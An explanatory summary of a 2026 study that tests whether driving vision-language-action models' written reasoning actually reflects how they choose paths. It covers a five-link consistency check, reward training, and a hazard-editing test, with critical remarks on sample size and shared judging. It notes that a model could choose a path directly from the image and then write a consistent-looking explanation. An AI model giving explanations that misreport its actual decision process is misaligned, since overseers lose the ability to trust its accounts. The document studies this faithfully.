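In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the decision, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached it. They compared two versions of an Alpamayo model, one with extra training on driving performance, on 200 scenes. The extra training often improved the planned path even when the explanation stayed the same or got worse, so better driving is not evidence of more faithful reasoning.

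Proof of faithfulness would require changing a step in the reasoning and following the effect. If a researcher changes "keep lane" to "turn right", for instance, the planned path should turn right, even though the image still favours going straight. Such tests are impractical during training, so Foutter and colleagues check five links instead:

- whether the description matches the scene
- whether the justification follows from the description
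- whether the chosen manoeuvre follows from the justification
- whether the path carries out the manoeuvre
- whether the path also fits the justification

An explanation passes only if all five links hold. Passing is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it, because a model could choose a path directly from the image and then write a consistent explanation for it.

The researchers trained a model to judge these links and used its judgements as a reward. On driving data from a country absent from the training set, 61.4% of explanations passed, compared with 43.4% after training on path accuracy alone. The paths became about 4% less accurate.

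They also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 driving scenes and measured how often a model both recognised the hazard and planned a suitable response because of it. Their model did so in 7.6% of scenes (5 of 66) and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6% (3 of 65). They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about two scenes, and even the best model failed in more than 90% of scenes. Gemini 3.1 Pro added the hazards, judged the responses and labelled the data behind the reward, which may have favoured the model trained on that reward. The test was open loop, so the models planned paths but did not drive them.
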